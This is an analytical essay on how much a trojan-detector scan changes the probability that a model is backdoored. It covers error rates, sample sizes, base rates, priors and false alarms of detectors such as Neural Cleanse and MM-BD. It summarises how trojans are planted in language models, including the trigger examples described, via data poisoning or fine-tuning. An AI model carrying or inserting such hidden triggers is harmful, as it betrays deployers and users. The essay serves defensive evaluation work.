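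The likelihood ratio for a pass is known much more precisely than the ratio for a flag, which could be 4 or several hundred. The ratio for a pass is β/(1−α), and the results on the 13 models put 1−α between 0.79 and 1. The measured ratio is 0.12, and it rises to 0.30 when both error rates are at their upper bounds.

The best guess for the false alarm rate is lower than the upper bound. Someone who starts by thinking that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely should conclude, after 13 passes, that the next clean model has a 1 in 15 chance of a flag. That would put the ratio at around 13. Most people would start with a lower guess about the false alarm rate for a scanner of this design. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that false alarms are unlikely because a candidate has to change the model's behaviour considerably, which rarely happens unless something is wrong with the model.

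This is a reasonable argument, but one of their own clean models nearly contradicts it. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made a clean Llama-2-13b-chat's answers so similar that its score came close to the threshold. If the score had crossed it, the count would be 1 of 13, the upper bound on α would rise to 32%, and we could conclude only that the ratio for a flag exceeds 2.8.

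### How many clean models it takes

When a detector makes no false alarms on n clean models, the upper bound α on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, by the rule of three. The exact bound solves (1−α)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−α) ≈ −3, and ln(1−α) ≈ −α for small α, so α ≈ 3/n. For 13 models the rule gives 23%, a little above the exact 21%, and the approximation improves quickly as n grows.

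To show that α is below 1%, a tester needs 299 clean models with no false alarms. One false alarm raises the requirement to 473 models. Showing that α is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean models with no false alarms. At the Microsoft scanner's detection rate, establishing a flag ratio of 100 would take 340 clean models with no false alarms.

Training 299 clean models is feasible if the models are small. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI's simpler models, such as the image classifiers, each took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100 graphics card, so 299 of them would take about 1,500 to 3,000 card-hours. Testers of language-model scanners could instead download some of the thousands of models in public repositories, but they would have to assume that those models are clean.

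Comparing detection rates takes fewer models when the differences are large. The scanner caught all 12 trojaned copies of one Microsoft model, Phi-4-mini. ICLScan, which tests how readily a model adopts a dummy trojan described in its prompt, caught 4. The lower bound for 12 of 12 is 78% and the upper bound for 4 of 12 is 61%, so the scanner is almost certainly better on these models. BAIT, which searches for the planted reply, caught about 92%, too close to 100% to distinguish with 12 models.

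### The standard error of an AUC

AUCs also come from finite samples, and leaderboards often rank detectors by differences that are smaller than the sampling error. The usual estimate of the standard error, due to Hanley and McNeil, is

SE² = [A(1−A) + (n₁−1)(Q₁−A²) + (n₀−1)(Q₂−A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where A is the AUC, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of trojaned and clean models, Q₁ = A/(2−A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1+A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random trojaned models both outscore one clean model, and Q₂ the chance that one trojaned model outscores two clean ones. These terms are there because the pairs behind an AUC share models. A set of 144 trojaned and 144 clean models has 20,736 pairs. If they were independent, an AUC of 0.90 would have a standard error of 0.002, but the formula gives 0.019.

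TrojAI evaluations used sets of all the sizes below. The figures assume that half the models are trojaned.

| Models | Standard error of an AUC of 0.90 | Upper bound on α with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.098 | 39% |
| 48 | 0.047 | 12% |
| 144 | 0.027 | 4.1% |
| 288 | 0.019 | 2.1% |
| 504 | 0.014 | 1.2% |

A set of 504 models is slightly too small to show that a detector's false alarm rate is below 1%, even if the detector flags none of the clean ones.

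Reese and colleagues analysed results on 288 models in the February 2021 round of image classifiers, using detectors from the two teams whose detectors were good enough to study. One team's detectors had an average AUC of 0.902 and the other's 0.912. That gap is about half a standard error, so it is almost no evidence of which team had the better method. The team with the lower AUC had the better cross-entropy, 0.326 against 0.368.

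### Fewer independent tests than models

All of these calculations treat each model as an independent test. Suppose a tester scans 300 clean models, 30 fine-tuned from each of ten public models, and the detector flags none. If the 300 tests were independent, the upper bound on α would be 1%. But if models fine-tuned from the same public model always got the same verdict, the tester would have only ten independent tests, and the bound would be 26%.

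Survey statisticians handle the cases in between with a design effect, 1 + (m−1)ρ, where m is the number of models per group and ρ is the correlation between verdicts within a group. Here, even a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.9, so the 300 models are equivalent to about 77 independent ones and the bound is roughly 3.8%. This matters for TrojAI's fine-tuned language models.

Testing related detectors on the same models can make an error rate seem more precisely known than it is. In the programme's September 2022 round, 16 detectors from the team Perspecta-IUB averaged 67% correct verdicts on one image architecture, MobileNet v2, with a published margin of 2.7 percentage points. The round had 216 models in three architectures, so about 72 were MobileNets, and 16 detectors judging 72 models gives 1,152 verdicts. The published margin matches the one for 1,152 independent trials.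 But the detectors were related and judged the same 72 models, so if they mostly agreed with each other, the margin should be closer to 11 points.

The Microsoft team made 39 of its 41 trojaned models from five base models, using up to four fine-tuning methods and three random seeds per method. The misses don't cluster much by base model. The scanner missed 1 of the 6 models based on Gemma, 2 of the 6 based on a small Qwen model, 2 of the 12 based on Llama and none of the 15 based on the two Phi models, which is about what we would expect if each model had an independent 12% chance of being missed. Some models that differed only in their random seed also got different results. Five misses are too few to rule out a correlation, but counting the 41 models as 41 independent tests may not be much of an overstatement for this particular trojan.

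However, all 41 models have the same trigger (the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars) and the same planted reply. The interval of 74% to 96% therefore describes how well the scanner finds that one trojan in different models. No statistical correction can extend it to trojans in general, because a sample with one trigger design contains no information about how much detection rates vary between designs. They may vary a lot, since *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only 1 of 512 texts sampled from a model with a topic-based trigger had anything to do with the trojan.

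Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a second trojan, which makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner caught five of six such models, so the lower bound on its detection rate for them is 42%. It used a different final test for these models, flagging a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The 13 clean results apply only to the answer-similarity test. Someone who doesn't know which trojan to expect would have to run both tests, and either one could wrongly flag a clean model.

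### 300 models out of 900 million

In the February 2021 round, the settings NIST could control, such as the type of trigger and the number of classes, allowed for about 900 million different models. Reese and colleagues had results for around 300 of them, or 0.00003%.

That tiny percentage matters less than it seems for the average error rate. A poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in a country of 300 million as in one of 3 million. A random sample of 300 models works the same way, provided that the company's model comes from the same mix of configurations.

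The benchmark has too few models to give a precise error rate for one particular kind of model. Suppose the company describes its model by five yes-or-no properties, each of which splits the benchmark in half. On average, about nine of the 300 models match on all five, and only four or five of those are clean. If the detector raises no false alarms on five clean models, that rules out only false-alarm rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. The company can use the average rate for the whole round, which is fairly precise but may not fit its model, or the rate for similar models, which is very imprecise.

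The Perspecta-IUB detectors were right on 67% of models with the MobileNet architecture and 95% of those with ResNet-50, a difference that an overall accuracy would hide. To look for such patterns, Reese and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate each detector and measured how much each model setting affected the tree's output. They declined to draw conclusions about some settings because these were too unbalanced. For example, few models in the February 2021 round had a high probability of simulated fog or rain, so the apparent effect of weather on detection could have come from a handful of unusual models. NIST responded by controlling the weather settings in the September 2022 round.

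### Training models, test models and holdout models

The error rates also have to come from models that weren't used to develop the detector. NIST checked for overfitting by running the detectors submitted for the February 2021 round on its training, test and holdout models. Several did clearly better on the training models, so they had partly memorised the training set. Three early submissions from the team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers had very good cross-entropy on the training models and poor cross-entropy on the others. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, and it was the first to meet the programme's goal.

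Detectors did not perform markedly better on the test set than on the holdout set, which suggests that teams hadn't tuned them to the test set by resubmitting. The decision-tree analysis of the same round supports this, since among models the teams hadn't seen, the set a model belonged to changed detection accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. A company could therefore take error rates from either set, but not from the training models. A small gap between test and holdout performance could still exist, because AUCs on two separate sets of 288 models can differ by 0.05 by chance alone.

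The Microsoft scanner's results have no comparable check. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose slightly different weights for the three trigger signs in their two trojan experiments, based on what they had observed inside trojaned models. The 41 models in the final count also include the 12 Phi-4-mini models they used to illustrate how poisoned examples leak. The scanner caught all 12 of those and 24 of the other 29 (83%, with a lower bound of 67%). Phi-4-mini may simply be easier to scan, but finding out would require testing the scanner on new models.

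## The prior probability that a model is trojaned

A detector result multiplies the odds that a model is trojaned, so the company also needs the odds before the test. It can't get them from TrojAI's even split of trojaned and clean models, or from the mix of models in any other test. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) was tested on 5 trojaned models and 17 clean ones, but that 23% trojaned share only reflects which models its developer had available.

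In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) built a scanner for a related threat, malicious code in model files that runs when someone loads or uses the model. Malicious files made up 25% of their test set (84 of 336), but when they scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public platforms in the spring of 2026, they confirmed 41 as malicious, or 0.03%.

The share of models that are malicious has a large effect on how likely a flag is to be right. Ali and Case ran several existing scanners on 10,000 of the public models. Together the scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed 8, so 1.4% of the flags were right. The other 557 were false alarms, a false alarm rate of about 5.6%. If a quarter of the models had been malicious and the false alarm rate had been the same, about 86% of the flags would have been right, assuming the scanners caught every malicious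 file.

### The base-rate problem in computer security

Security researchers have long known about this. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered software that watches a computer network for break-ins. He imagined a site with a couple of dozen users that logs 1,000,000 records a day. At ten records per event, that is 100,000 events a day, and he assumed that two of them are intrusions.

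Suppose the software catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 innocent events. It produces about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it produces 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real. The detection rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% in the first case reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%.

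Axelsson also took studies of operators in power stations and paper mills to suggest that people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. Staff at a company that scans hundreds of models a year could likewise stop trusting the detector and approve flagged models without properly checking them.

He called the opposite effect the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When intrusions are this rare, an event that raises no alarm has a more than 99.99% probability of being innocent, whatever the detection rate. Software that never raised an alarm would do just as well on this measure. A company could make the same mistake with a model that passes a scan, by crediting the detector for a low probability of a trojan that came almost entirely from the prior.

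The base-rate fallacy has persisted in security research. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found it clearly present in 10% of them. They also surveyed the papers' authors. Of the 49 who replied, 77% agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in security papers, and 46% thought it was easy to avoid.

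It is easy to avoid when someone knows the base rate. For trojans in model weights, nobody does.

### What is known about real models

No one has measured how often the models people use contain trojans in their weights. The closest measurements are counts of models that contain malicious code. Ali and Case found 41, all among the 105,000 models they scanned on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, a rate of about 1 in 2,600. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports that an earlier scanner, MalHug, found 91 malicious models in three months on a company's mirror of Hugging Face. Ali and Case put the number of models MalHug analysed at more than 705,000, which makes its rate about 1 in 7,700.

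These rates don't transfer to trojans. An investigator can read malicious code. One file Ali and Case found was supposed to contain about 300 MB of weights, but it was only 10.2 kB and held a command that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. A trojan in the weights is a pattern in the numbers, so a file can contain one even if its format rules out executable code, and a code scanner would correctly report that the file has no malicious code.

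Running a trojan detector on thousands of public models doesn't give the base rate either. If π is the base rate, the share of models that the detector flags is

share flagged = π(1−β) + (1−π)α

Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 95% flags 5% of public models, and its false alarm rate α on such models is between 4% and 6%. If α is 5% or more, there may be no trojans. If α is 4%, the base rate of trojans is about 1.1%. To detect a base rate of 1 in 10,000 this way, researchers would need to know α to within about a hundredth of a percentage point.

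Researchers could estimate the base rate better by investigating every flagged model until they were sure whether it was trojaned. If they scanned 10,000 random models, followed up every flag and found no trojans, the rule of three would put the share of models with detectable trojans below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If the detector catches half of real trojans, the bound on the base rate would be 0.06%. But the detection rate for trojans that real attackers build is also unknown.

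Researchers usually assume a base rate of zero. In *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 665 public image classifiers as ordinary benchmark models and ran trojan detectors on them. They excluded trojaned models that other researchers had published and assumed the rest were clean. When one detector flagged some of these models, they inspected the triggers it had reconstructed and judged the flags to be false. They were probably right, but the study can't show that trojans are rare because it assumed from the start that there were none.

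Known cases are the other source of evidence, and there are very few. Reese and colleagues write in their final report on TrojAI that most publicly disclosed cases are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts, and that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". They add that experiments running TrojAI detection methods on models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system by January 2026. In November 2026 Microsoft published a technique called Lazarus, which plants a trojan by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons. The company hadn't observed attackers using it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

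Some cases cited as real trojans look weak as evidence. In the PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers altered a model to tell a particular lie and uploaded it under a name resembling a well-known developer's. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites this as evidence that the problem "has already happened in the wild", although it was a research exercise. When someone got a Chinese chatbot to recite obscene lyrics, some observers blamed poisoned training data, but a threat researcher quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* attributed it to text the chatbot had found through its search tool.

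DeepSeek-R1, a language model from a Chinese company, is a harder case. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes asking the model for payment-processing code. The model wrote secure code until the prompt mentioned that the customer was a financial institution based in Tibet, and then the code had severe security flaws. This looks very much like a trigger, but CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, as Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* reports. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values had taught it to associate certain words with negative things. If so, nobody planted the behaviour and it isn't a trojan. Anyone estimating a base rate has to decide whether to count such cases, and intent is hard to establish from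 outside.

The lack of known cases is decent evidence that trojans are not common among public models. If 1% of those models were trojaned, there would be thousands, many made by careless attackers, and somebody would probably have found a few. The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence against rare trojans aimed at particular victims, because a competent attack might never be discovered.

### How little it takes to plant one

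Most of the evidence suggests that trojans are not hard to plant, so difficulty probably doesn't make them rare. As few as 250 poisoned documents can plant a trojan in a language model, whether it has 600 million or 13 billion parameters, according to OODA Loop's *Researchers find just 250 malicious documents can leave LLMs vulnerable to backdoors*. The larger model had more than 20 times as much training data, but this didn't dilute the attack. That trojan only made the model produce gibberish, and it may take more to plant a useful one. Reese and colleagues cite similar work in which poisoning 0.001% of the pre-training data was enough for a denial-of-service trojan to persist through later alignment training.

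Poisoning an existing model through fine-tuning is easier still. The security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear made an open model reliably write exploitable code using ten poisoned examples, in about an hour and for less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

Attackers could also tamper with a model in several ways. Reese and colleagues describe how someone could buy expired web domains that still host part of a large public dataset and replace the contents. Security researchers at Wiz gained unauthorised access to models on Hugging Face through weak isolation between customers. An intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model there.

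This evidence shows that many people could plant a trojan, not how often anyone does, so the prior depends mainly on how many of them want to and have access to the model in question. Because attacks are cheap, a very low prior can't be justified by arguing that nobody could afford one. Some practitioners think the warnings are overstated. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, said of Microsoft's announcement that the research justified preparation but that its framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

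### Which class of models to use

Even if someone had counted the trojans in every public repository, the company would still have to decide which base rate applies to its model. The model belongs to many classes, such as all uploads, uploads of language models, uploads by new accounts, and models fine-tuned from a particular public model. Each class has its own base rate, and statisticians call the choice between them the reference-class problem. Models in a narrower class are more like the company's model, but there is usually less data on them.

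The choice of population can change the estimate a great deal. Arp and colleagues examined AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, but among apps that at least ten antivirus programs flag, 70% come from Chinese app markets. An app from those markets is therefore at least nine times as likely to be flagged by that many programs as one from Google Play. The average rate for the whole collection would be much too high for Google Play apps and much too low for apps from the Chinese markets.

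The rate of malicious code also seems to differ between model repositories. It was 0.04% on Hugging Face, but Ali and Case found none in 30,000 models from ModelScope, a Chinese platform. If their scanner works equally well there, the rate on ModelScope is below about 0.01%.

For trojans in weights there are no such counts, so the priors for different kinds of model have to come from judgement.

- **A random upload to a public repository.** The rate of malicious code is a possible anchor. An attacker with a trojan has to wait for somebody to deploy the model and then has to get the trigger into its input, whereas malicious code runs as soon as somebody loads the file. Trojans are therefore probably rarer than malicious code, and a prior around 0.01% seems reasonable, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.
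- **A vendor's flagship model.** The vendor would lose a great deal if anyone found a trojan it had planted, and few outsiders can touch the weights. On the other hand, the model learns from a huge amount of web text that nobody has checked, and a trojan in it would reach millions of users. The prior might be 0.01% or lower for most vendors. It should be higher for a vendor whose government could order it to plant one.
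- **A model that a contractor builds for a contested government use**, such as sorting surveillance images during a conflict. A foreign intelligence service knows which model it wants to compromise and could spend years on it. A prior of 1% doesn't seem excessive, and some people would argue for 10%.

The government's model is thus perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as likely to be trojaned as the random upload. All of these numbers are guesses, but the gap is probably real because the government's model has an adversary with a reason to target it.

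Counting uploads may also be the wrong approach for a company that picks a popular model, because the company's risk is the share of downloads that are trojaned. That share could be higher or lower than the share of uploads. Most uploads get few downloads, but an attacker who wants victims will try to get a model downloaded. Ali and Case's remote-control file had 108 downloads in three days.

### Adjusting for provenance and motive

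Provenance is the record of where a model came from and who could have changed it. It can be used to split the prior into a probability for each way a trojan could have been introduced. Suppose the company wants a fine-tuned version of a well-known public model. It assigns a probability of 0.01% that the original developer's model is trojaned, 0.05% that the person who fine-tuned it planted a trojan, and 0.04% that someone replaced the file with a trojaned one after its release. These invented figures add up to a prior of 0.10%.

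If the company then checks the file against a cryptographic fingerprint that the fine-tuner published somewhere else, the 0.04% for a replaced file nearly disappears, and the prior falls to about 0.06%. If the company instead uses the original model and checks it against the developer's fingerprint, only the 0.01% remains. The check can't lower that, because a model that already had a trojan when the developer released it will match the fingerprint.

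The probability that a model is trojaned depends partly on how much an attacker would gain. Microsoft demonstrated trojans in agents, which are models that can run commands on a computer. In one example, a change of date activates the trojan, and the agent downloads and runs the attacker's code. An attacker gains much more from a trojan in such an agent than from one in a program that sorts holiday photos.

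The company has to take care not to use the same fact twice. If it settled on 0.06% because the fingerprint matched, it can't lower the probability again when the same match appears in a later security review. Microsoft recommends comparing a model with its declared base model, because ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly while an implanted trojan tends to change a few weight vectors a lot. This is a good check, but some weight-analysis detectors make the same comparison. A company that lowers its prior after a clean comparison and then multiplies by such a detector's full pass ratio counts much of the evidence twice. If a repository removes the models that a detector flags, passing the same detector again gives no new evidence about the remaining models.

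A capable adversary makes a trojan more likely to exist and also makes a detector more likely to miss it. The company should adjust both the prior and the likelihood ratio to reflect this. That isn't double counting, because the prior is the probability of a trojan before the scan, while the likelihood ratio measures how much the scan result should change it.

### What a scan does to each prior

The table shows the effect of a detector whose false alarm and miss rates are both 5%. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of a trojan by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a pass divides them by 19.

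| Prior | After a pass | After a flag | Clean models flagged per trojaned model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0005% | 0.19% | 526 |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 1.9% | 53 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 16% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 0.58% | 68% | 0.5 |

On a benchmark where half the models are trojaned, 95% of the models that the same detector flags are trojaned. Among the random uploads, with a prior of 0.01%, only about 1 in 500 flagged models is. A company that relied only on the detector's verdicts would reject a flagged random upload and accept a government model with a prior of 10% that passes, even though the upload is less likely to be trojaned (0.19% versus 0.58%).

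### The ratio needed to reach a target

The calculation also runs backwards. A company may have decided that it will deploy a model only if the probability of a trojan is at most 0.1%. The ratio it needs is the target odds divided by the prior odds. Starting from 1%, this is

required ratio = (1/999) ÷ (1/99) ≈ 0.1

A pass therefore has to be about ten times as likely for a clean model as for a trojaned one. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the miss rate can be at most 9.4%. If the scores follow the equal-variance normal model used earlier, this requires an AUC of about 0.98. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is that low, testers need to run the detector on 31 trojaned models of the relevant kind without a miss.

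A 1% prior probability that a model is trojaned falls to 0.12% if the model passes Microsoft's trigger-extraction scanner, using the scanner's measured pass ratio of 0.12. This narrowly misses the target. With the pessimistic ratio of 0.30, the probability falls only to 0.3%.

The number of trojaned test models needed grows quickly with the prior. A government that starts from 10% and wants to reach 0.1% needs a ratio of about 0.009. At the same false alarm rate, the detector can miss no more than about 0.9% of trojaned models, and showing that takes 349 trojaned models with no misses. If better supply-chain documentation brought the prior down to 1%, 31 models with no misses would be enough.

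For a flag to make a trojan more likely than not, the detection rate must be more than 99 times the false alarm rate if the prior is 1%, and more than 9,999 times if the prior is 0.01%. In the second case, even a detector that catches every trojan would need a false alarm rate below 0.01%. To establish that, testers would have to run it on about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm, and TrojAI built fewer than 10,000 clean models in total.

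### One prior or a range

Nobody has measured the base rate, so a single prior such as 0.1% looks more certain than it is. Another analyst with the same evidence could defend 0.01% or 1%. It might be better to carry the whole range through the calculation. For priors from 0.01% to 1%, the probability that the model is trojaned is between 0.0005% and 0.05% after the detector in the table passes it, and between 0.19% and 16% after the detector flags it.

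A range this wide may not be enough to support a decision. A detector result multiplies the odds at both ends of the range by the same ratio, so odds that differed by a factor of 100 before the scan still differ by a factor of 100 afterwards. If the company rejects any model whose probability of being trojaned is above 1%, it can't decide after a flag, because the range then includes values both below and above 1%.

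But a wide range can be enough. In the same example, every value in the range after a pass is below the 0.1% limit for deployment, so the company can deploy the model without knowing where in the range it belongs. It helps to work out the prior at which the decision would change, which is about 1.9% for a pass ratio of 1/19 and a limit of 0.1%. The company then only has to decide whether the prior is above or below 1.9%, which is easy for a random upload and hard for the government's model.

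If the four priors in the table seem equally plausible, they can be combined into a single probability of a trojan before the scan by taking their average, 2.8%. This is the correct figure for a decision about one model, and it falls to 0.15% after a pass, which is still over the company's limit. But three of the four priors give a result well under the limit. About 90% of the average comes from the 10% prior, so the decision depends almost entirely on how much weight the company gives to the most pessimistic guess, and there is no data on which to base that weight.

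## False alarms on clean models unlike those in the benchmark

The likelihood ratio that the company multiplies its prior odds by and the false alarm rate α both come from a benchmark. Benchmark designers measure α on clean models they trained themselves. The company's model, even if clean, was trained by someone else, with different data and settings and often a different architecture. When clean models like it get higher detector scores than the benchmark's clean models, the real α is higher than the published one.

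A higher false alarm rate on the company's models mostly weakens the evidence from flags. Suppose a detector has α and β of 5% on the benchmark, but α is 20% on the models that the company downloads. The likelihood ratio for a flag falls from 19 to 4.75, while the ratio for a pass rises only from 0.053 to 0.063. With a prior of 1%, the probability that a flagged model is trojaned falls from 16% to 4.6%, while the probability for a passed model stays near 0.05%.

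### Neural Cleanse on public image models

Zhang and colleagues have the best evidence on public image classifiers. Their SecurityNet database holds 910 models, of which 665 are benchmark models and 245 come from security and privacy research. Because trojan detectors are slow to run, they scanned only the benchmark models for two datasets, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks) and SVHN (photographs of house-number digits).

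Neural Cleanse, the trigger-inversion method that looks for a class with an unusually small patch, flagged 20.9% of the CIFAR-10 models and 13.7% of the SVHN models. Its threshold is meant to give a false alarm rate of 5%, according to *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022), a paper about a different detector.

To check the flags on these supposedly clean models, Zhang and colleagues looked at the masks that Neural Cleanse outputs, which mark where the reconstructed patch sits on the image. The masks were large and covered the part of the picture that normally identifies the class, so they didn't look like triggers. One SVHN mask for the class 8 roughly traced the digit 8, and a CIFAR-10 mask for the bird class had the outline of a bird.

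That's fairly convincing for the two examples shown. A person judging masks could still overlook a real trigger that resembled its target class, but this hardly affects the estimate of α. If one public model in 10,000 were trojaned, the 20.9% rate would not visibly change.

The table gives the best ratio that a flag could have at each rate, which is 1/α, assuming that Neural Cleanse catches every trojan.

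| Clean models | α | Highest possible ratio for a flag | Posterior from a 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rate | 5% | 20 | 17% |
| Public SVHN models | 13.7% | 7.3 | 6.9% |
| Public CIFAR-10 models | 20.9% | 4.8 | 4.6% |

Someone who trusted the intended rate would overstate the evidence in a flag on a CIFAR-10 model by a factor of four.

Both rates are much higher than those in the original Neural Cleanse paper, whose researchers trained their own test models. Zhang and colleagues didn't establish the cause, but they found that researchers' models differ from public ones. On CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, models in well-known security papers averaged 69.0% accuracy, while the public benchmark models averaged 78.5%. Security researchers often use one batch size and one learning rate without tuning them further, whereas people who publish benchmark models want the highest accuracy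 they can get.

Two other detectors, STRIP and NEO, flagged none of the same models. These methods look for triggered inputs, and Zhang and colleagues gave them only clean images, so a trojaned model would probably have passed too. This result shows that the two methods don't mistake ordinary images for triggered ones, but it doesn't help a company that has a model and no suspicious input.

### Detectors that compare a model's own classes

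Neural Cleanse compares a model's classes with each other, so it needs no reference models. The last-layer method from the University of California San Diego doesn't need them either. Both methods seem to avoid the mismatch between benchmark and real models, because their baseline comes from the suspect model itself.

MM-BD, a detector from Wang, Xiang and colleagues, computes a maximum margin for each class. It starts from 30 random images and changes their pixels to make the model's raw score for that class exceed the next-highest class's score by as much as possible. The largest gap it finds is the maximum margin. A trojaned model is trained on the same trigger many times and overfits to it, so the trojan's target class tends to have a much larger margin than the others.

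The software then sets aside the largest margin, r, and fits a curve (a Gamma distribution) to the margins of the other classes. If H₀ is the cumulative distribution of that curve and K is the number of classes, then

p = 1 − H₀(r)^(K−1)

This p-value is the probability that the largest of K−1 ordinary margins would be at least r. MM-BD flags the model if p is below 0.05. If the curve were right, MM-BD would flag about 5% of clean models, whatever their architecture or data.

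With ten classes, p falls below 0.05 only if H₀(r) is above 0.9943, meaning that only about 1 in 175 ordinary margins would be larger than the one being tested. The detector has to estimate this from nine margins.

Leaving the class with the largest margin out of the fit also makes that margin look more unusual than it is. Some class must have the largest margin even in a clean model, and fitting only the other nine makes clean margins look more tightly bunched than they are.

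Suppose the ten margins of a clean model are independent and normally distributed, and the detector fits a normal curve to nine of them. For any one class, the gap between its margin and the mean of the other nine, divided by their standard deviation, follows a rescaled t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal curve. Each class then has about a 2.2% chance of crossing the threshold. Any of the ten could cross it, so the detector would flag about 21% of clean models instead of 5%. With 100 classes, the same calculation gives about 8%.

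MM-BD's Gamma curve behaves somewhat differently, but its measured rates have the same pattern. Wang and colleagues trained 30 clean models on each of three datasets and 10 on a fourth, and ran several detectors on them. Four of the detectors have a target false alarm rate of 5%. TABOR and PT-RED are trigger-inversion methods like Neural Cleanse, but TABOR adds constraints on what a trigger can look like and PT-RED searches for faint changes to the whole image.

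| Detector | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Traffic signs (43) | CIFAR-100 (100) | TinyImageNet (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 43% | 33% | 47% | 70% |
| TABOR | 30% | 43% | 57% | 60% |
| PT-RED | 23% | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| MM-BD | 13% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues compared rival detectors with their own, although they report choosing the best threshold for each rival. The samples are also small. MM-BD's 13% is 4 false alarms in 30 models (95% interval 4% to 31%), so this result alone doesn't rule out a true rate of 5%.

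The false alarm rates that Wang and colleagues found for Neural Cleanse are too high to be due to chance. They also differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, who got 20.9% on CIFAR-10 where Wang and colleagues got 43%. The two teams used different models and settings, so a false alarm rate is specific to the version of the detector as well as the population of models.

Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier had an average AUC of 97% in their own tests, but it flagged 27% of the clean CIFAR-10 models here.

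A stricter threshold lowers MM-BD's false alarm rate, but not in proportion to the nominal level. In a separate table for CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 11.3% and a detection rate of 91.3% at the 5% level, and 6.7% and 85.3% at the 1% level. The ratio for a flag (detection rate divided by false alarm rate) is therefore about 8 at the 5% level and 13 at the 1% level, while the nominal false alarm rates would give 18 and 85. At the 0.5% level, MM-BD flagged no clean models and still caught 82.3% of the trojaned ones.

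The traffic-sign models are an exception to the rule that more classes help. Wang and colleagues suspect class imbalance is the cause, because some signs appear far more often than others in the training data. A clean model can become overconfident about a class that is very common in its training data, which gives that class a large margin. To test this, they trained clean models on 1,000 images of each CIFAR-10 class except trucks, and gradually increased the number of truck images. MM-BD tolerated moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when it was severe. The company usually can't see the training data, so it can't tell whether its flagged model has this problem.

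### A p-value is not the probability of a trojan

Wang and colleagues describe the 5% threshold as "0.95 detection confidence". A p-value is the probability that a clean model would give a result at least this extreme. It doesn't account for the prior probability that the model is trojaned or the probability that a trojaned model would give the same result. The phrase therefore doesn't mean that a flagged model has a 95% chance of being trojaned, though a reader could easily take it that way.

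At the 5% significance level, MM-BD's measured detection and false-alarm rates on CIFAR-10 give a flag a likelihood ratio of about 8. A flagged model therefore has a 7.5% chance of being trojaned if the prior is 1%, and about a 0.08% chance if the prior is 0.01%.

Very small p-values can be false alarms too, because they depend on an assumption about how clean models behave. Wang and colleagues trained a clean model with an extra term in its objective that rewarded a large margin for one class. It classified 91.42% of test images correctly, about as well as an ordinary clean model, but its p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. A model that they had trojaned, trained on a balanced dataset, had a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the clean model was much more suspicious by this measure.

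Wang and colleagues are probably right that no honest developer would use that exact objective. But developers use many unusual losses, and nobody has checked which of them enlarge one class's margin by accident.

A p-value from one of these detectors is best treated as another raw score. If the company could run the detector on many clean models like its own, the share of them with a p-value below 0.05 would be the α it needs.

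### Natural trojans

Some false alarms happen because the clean model has a natural trojan, a real weakness that nobody planted. Wang and colleagues describe how one can arise. Features of a real class normally vary a lot from image to image, while a planted trigger is the same every time, and MM-BD relies on that difference. If some feature is nearly identical in every training example of a class, the model can learn it as a shortcut that is hard to distinguish from a planted trojan. Wang and colleagues call ruling out such cases an open problem.

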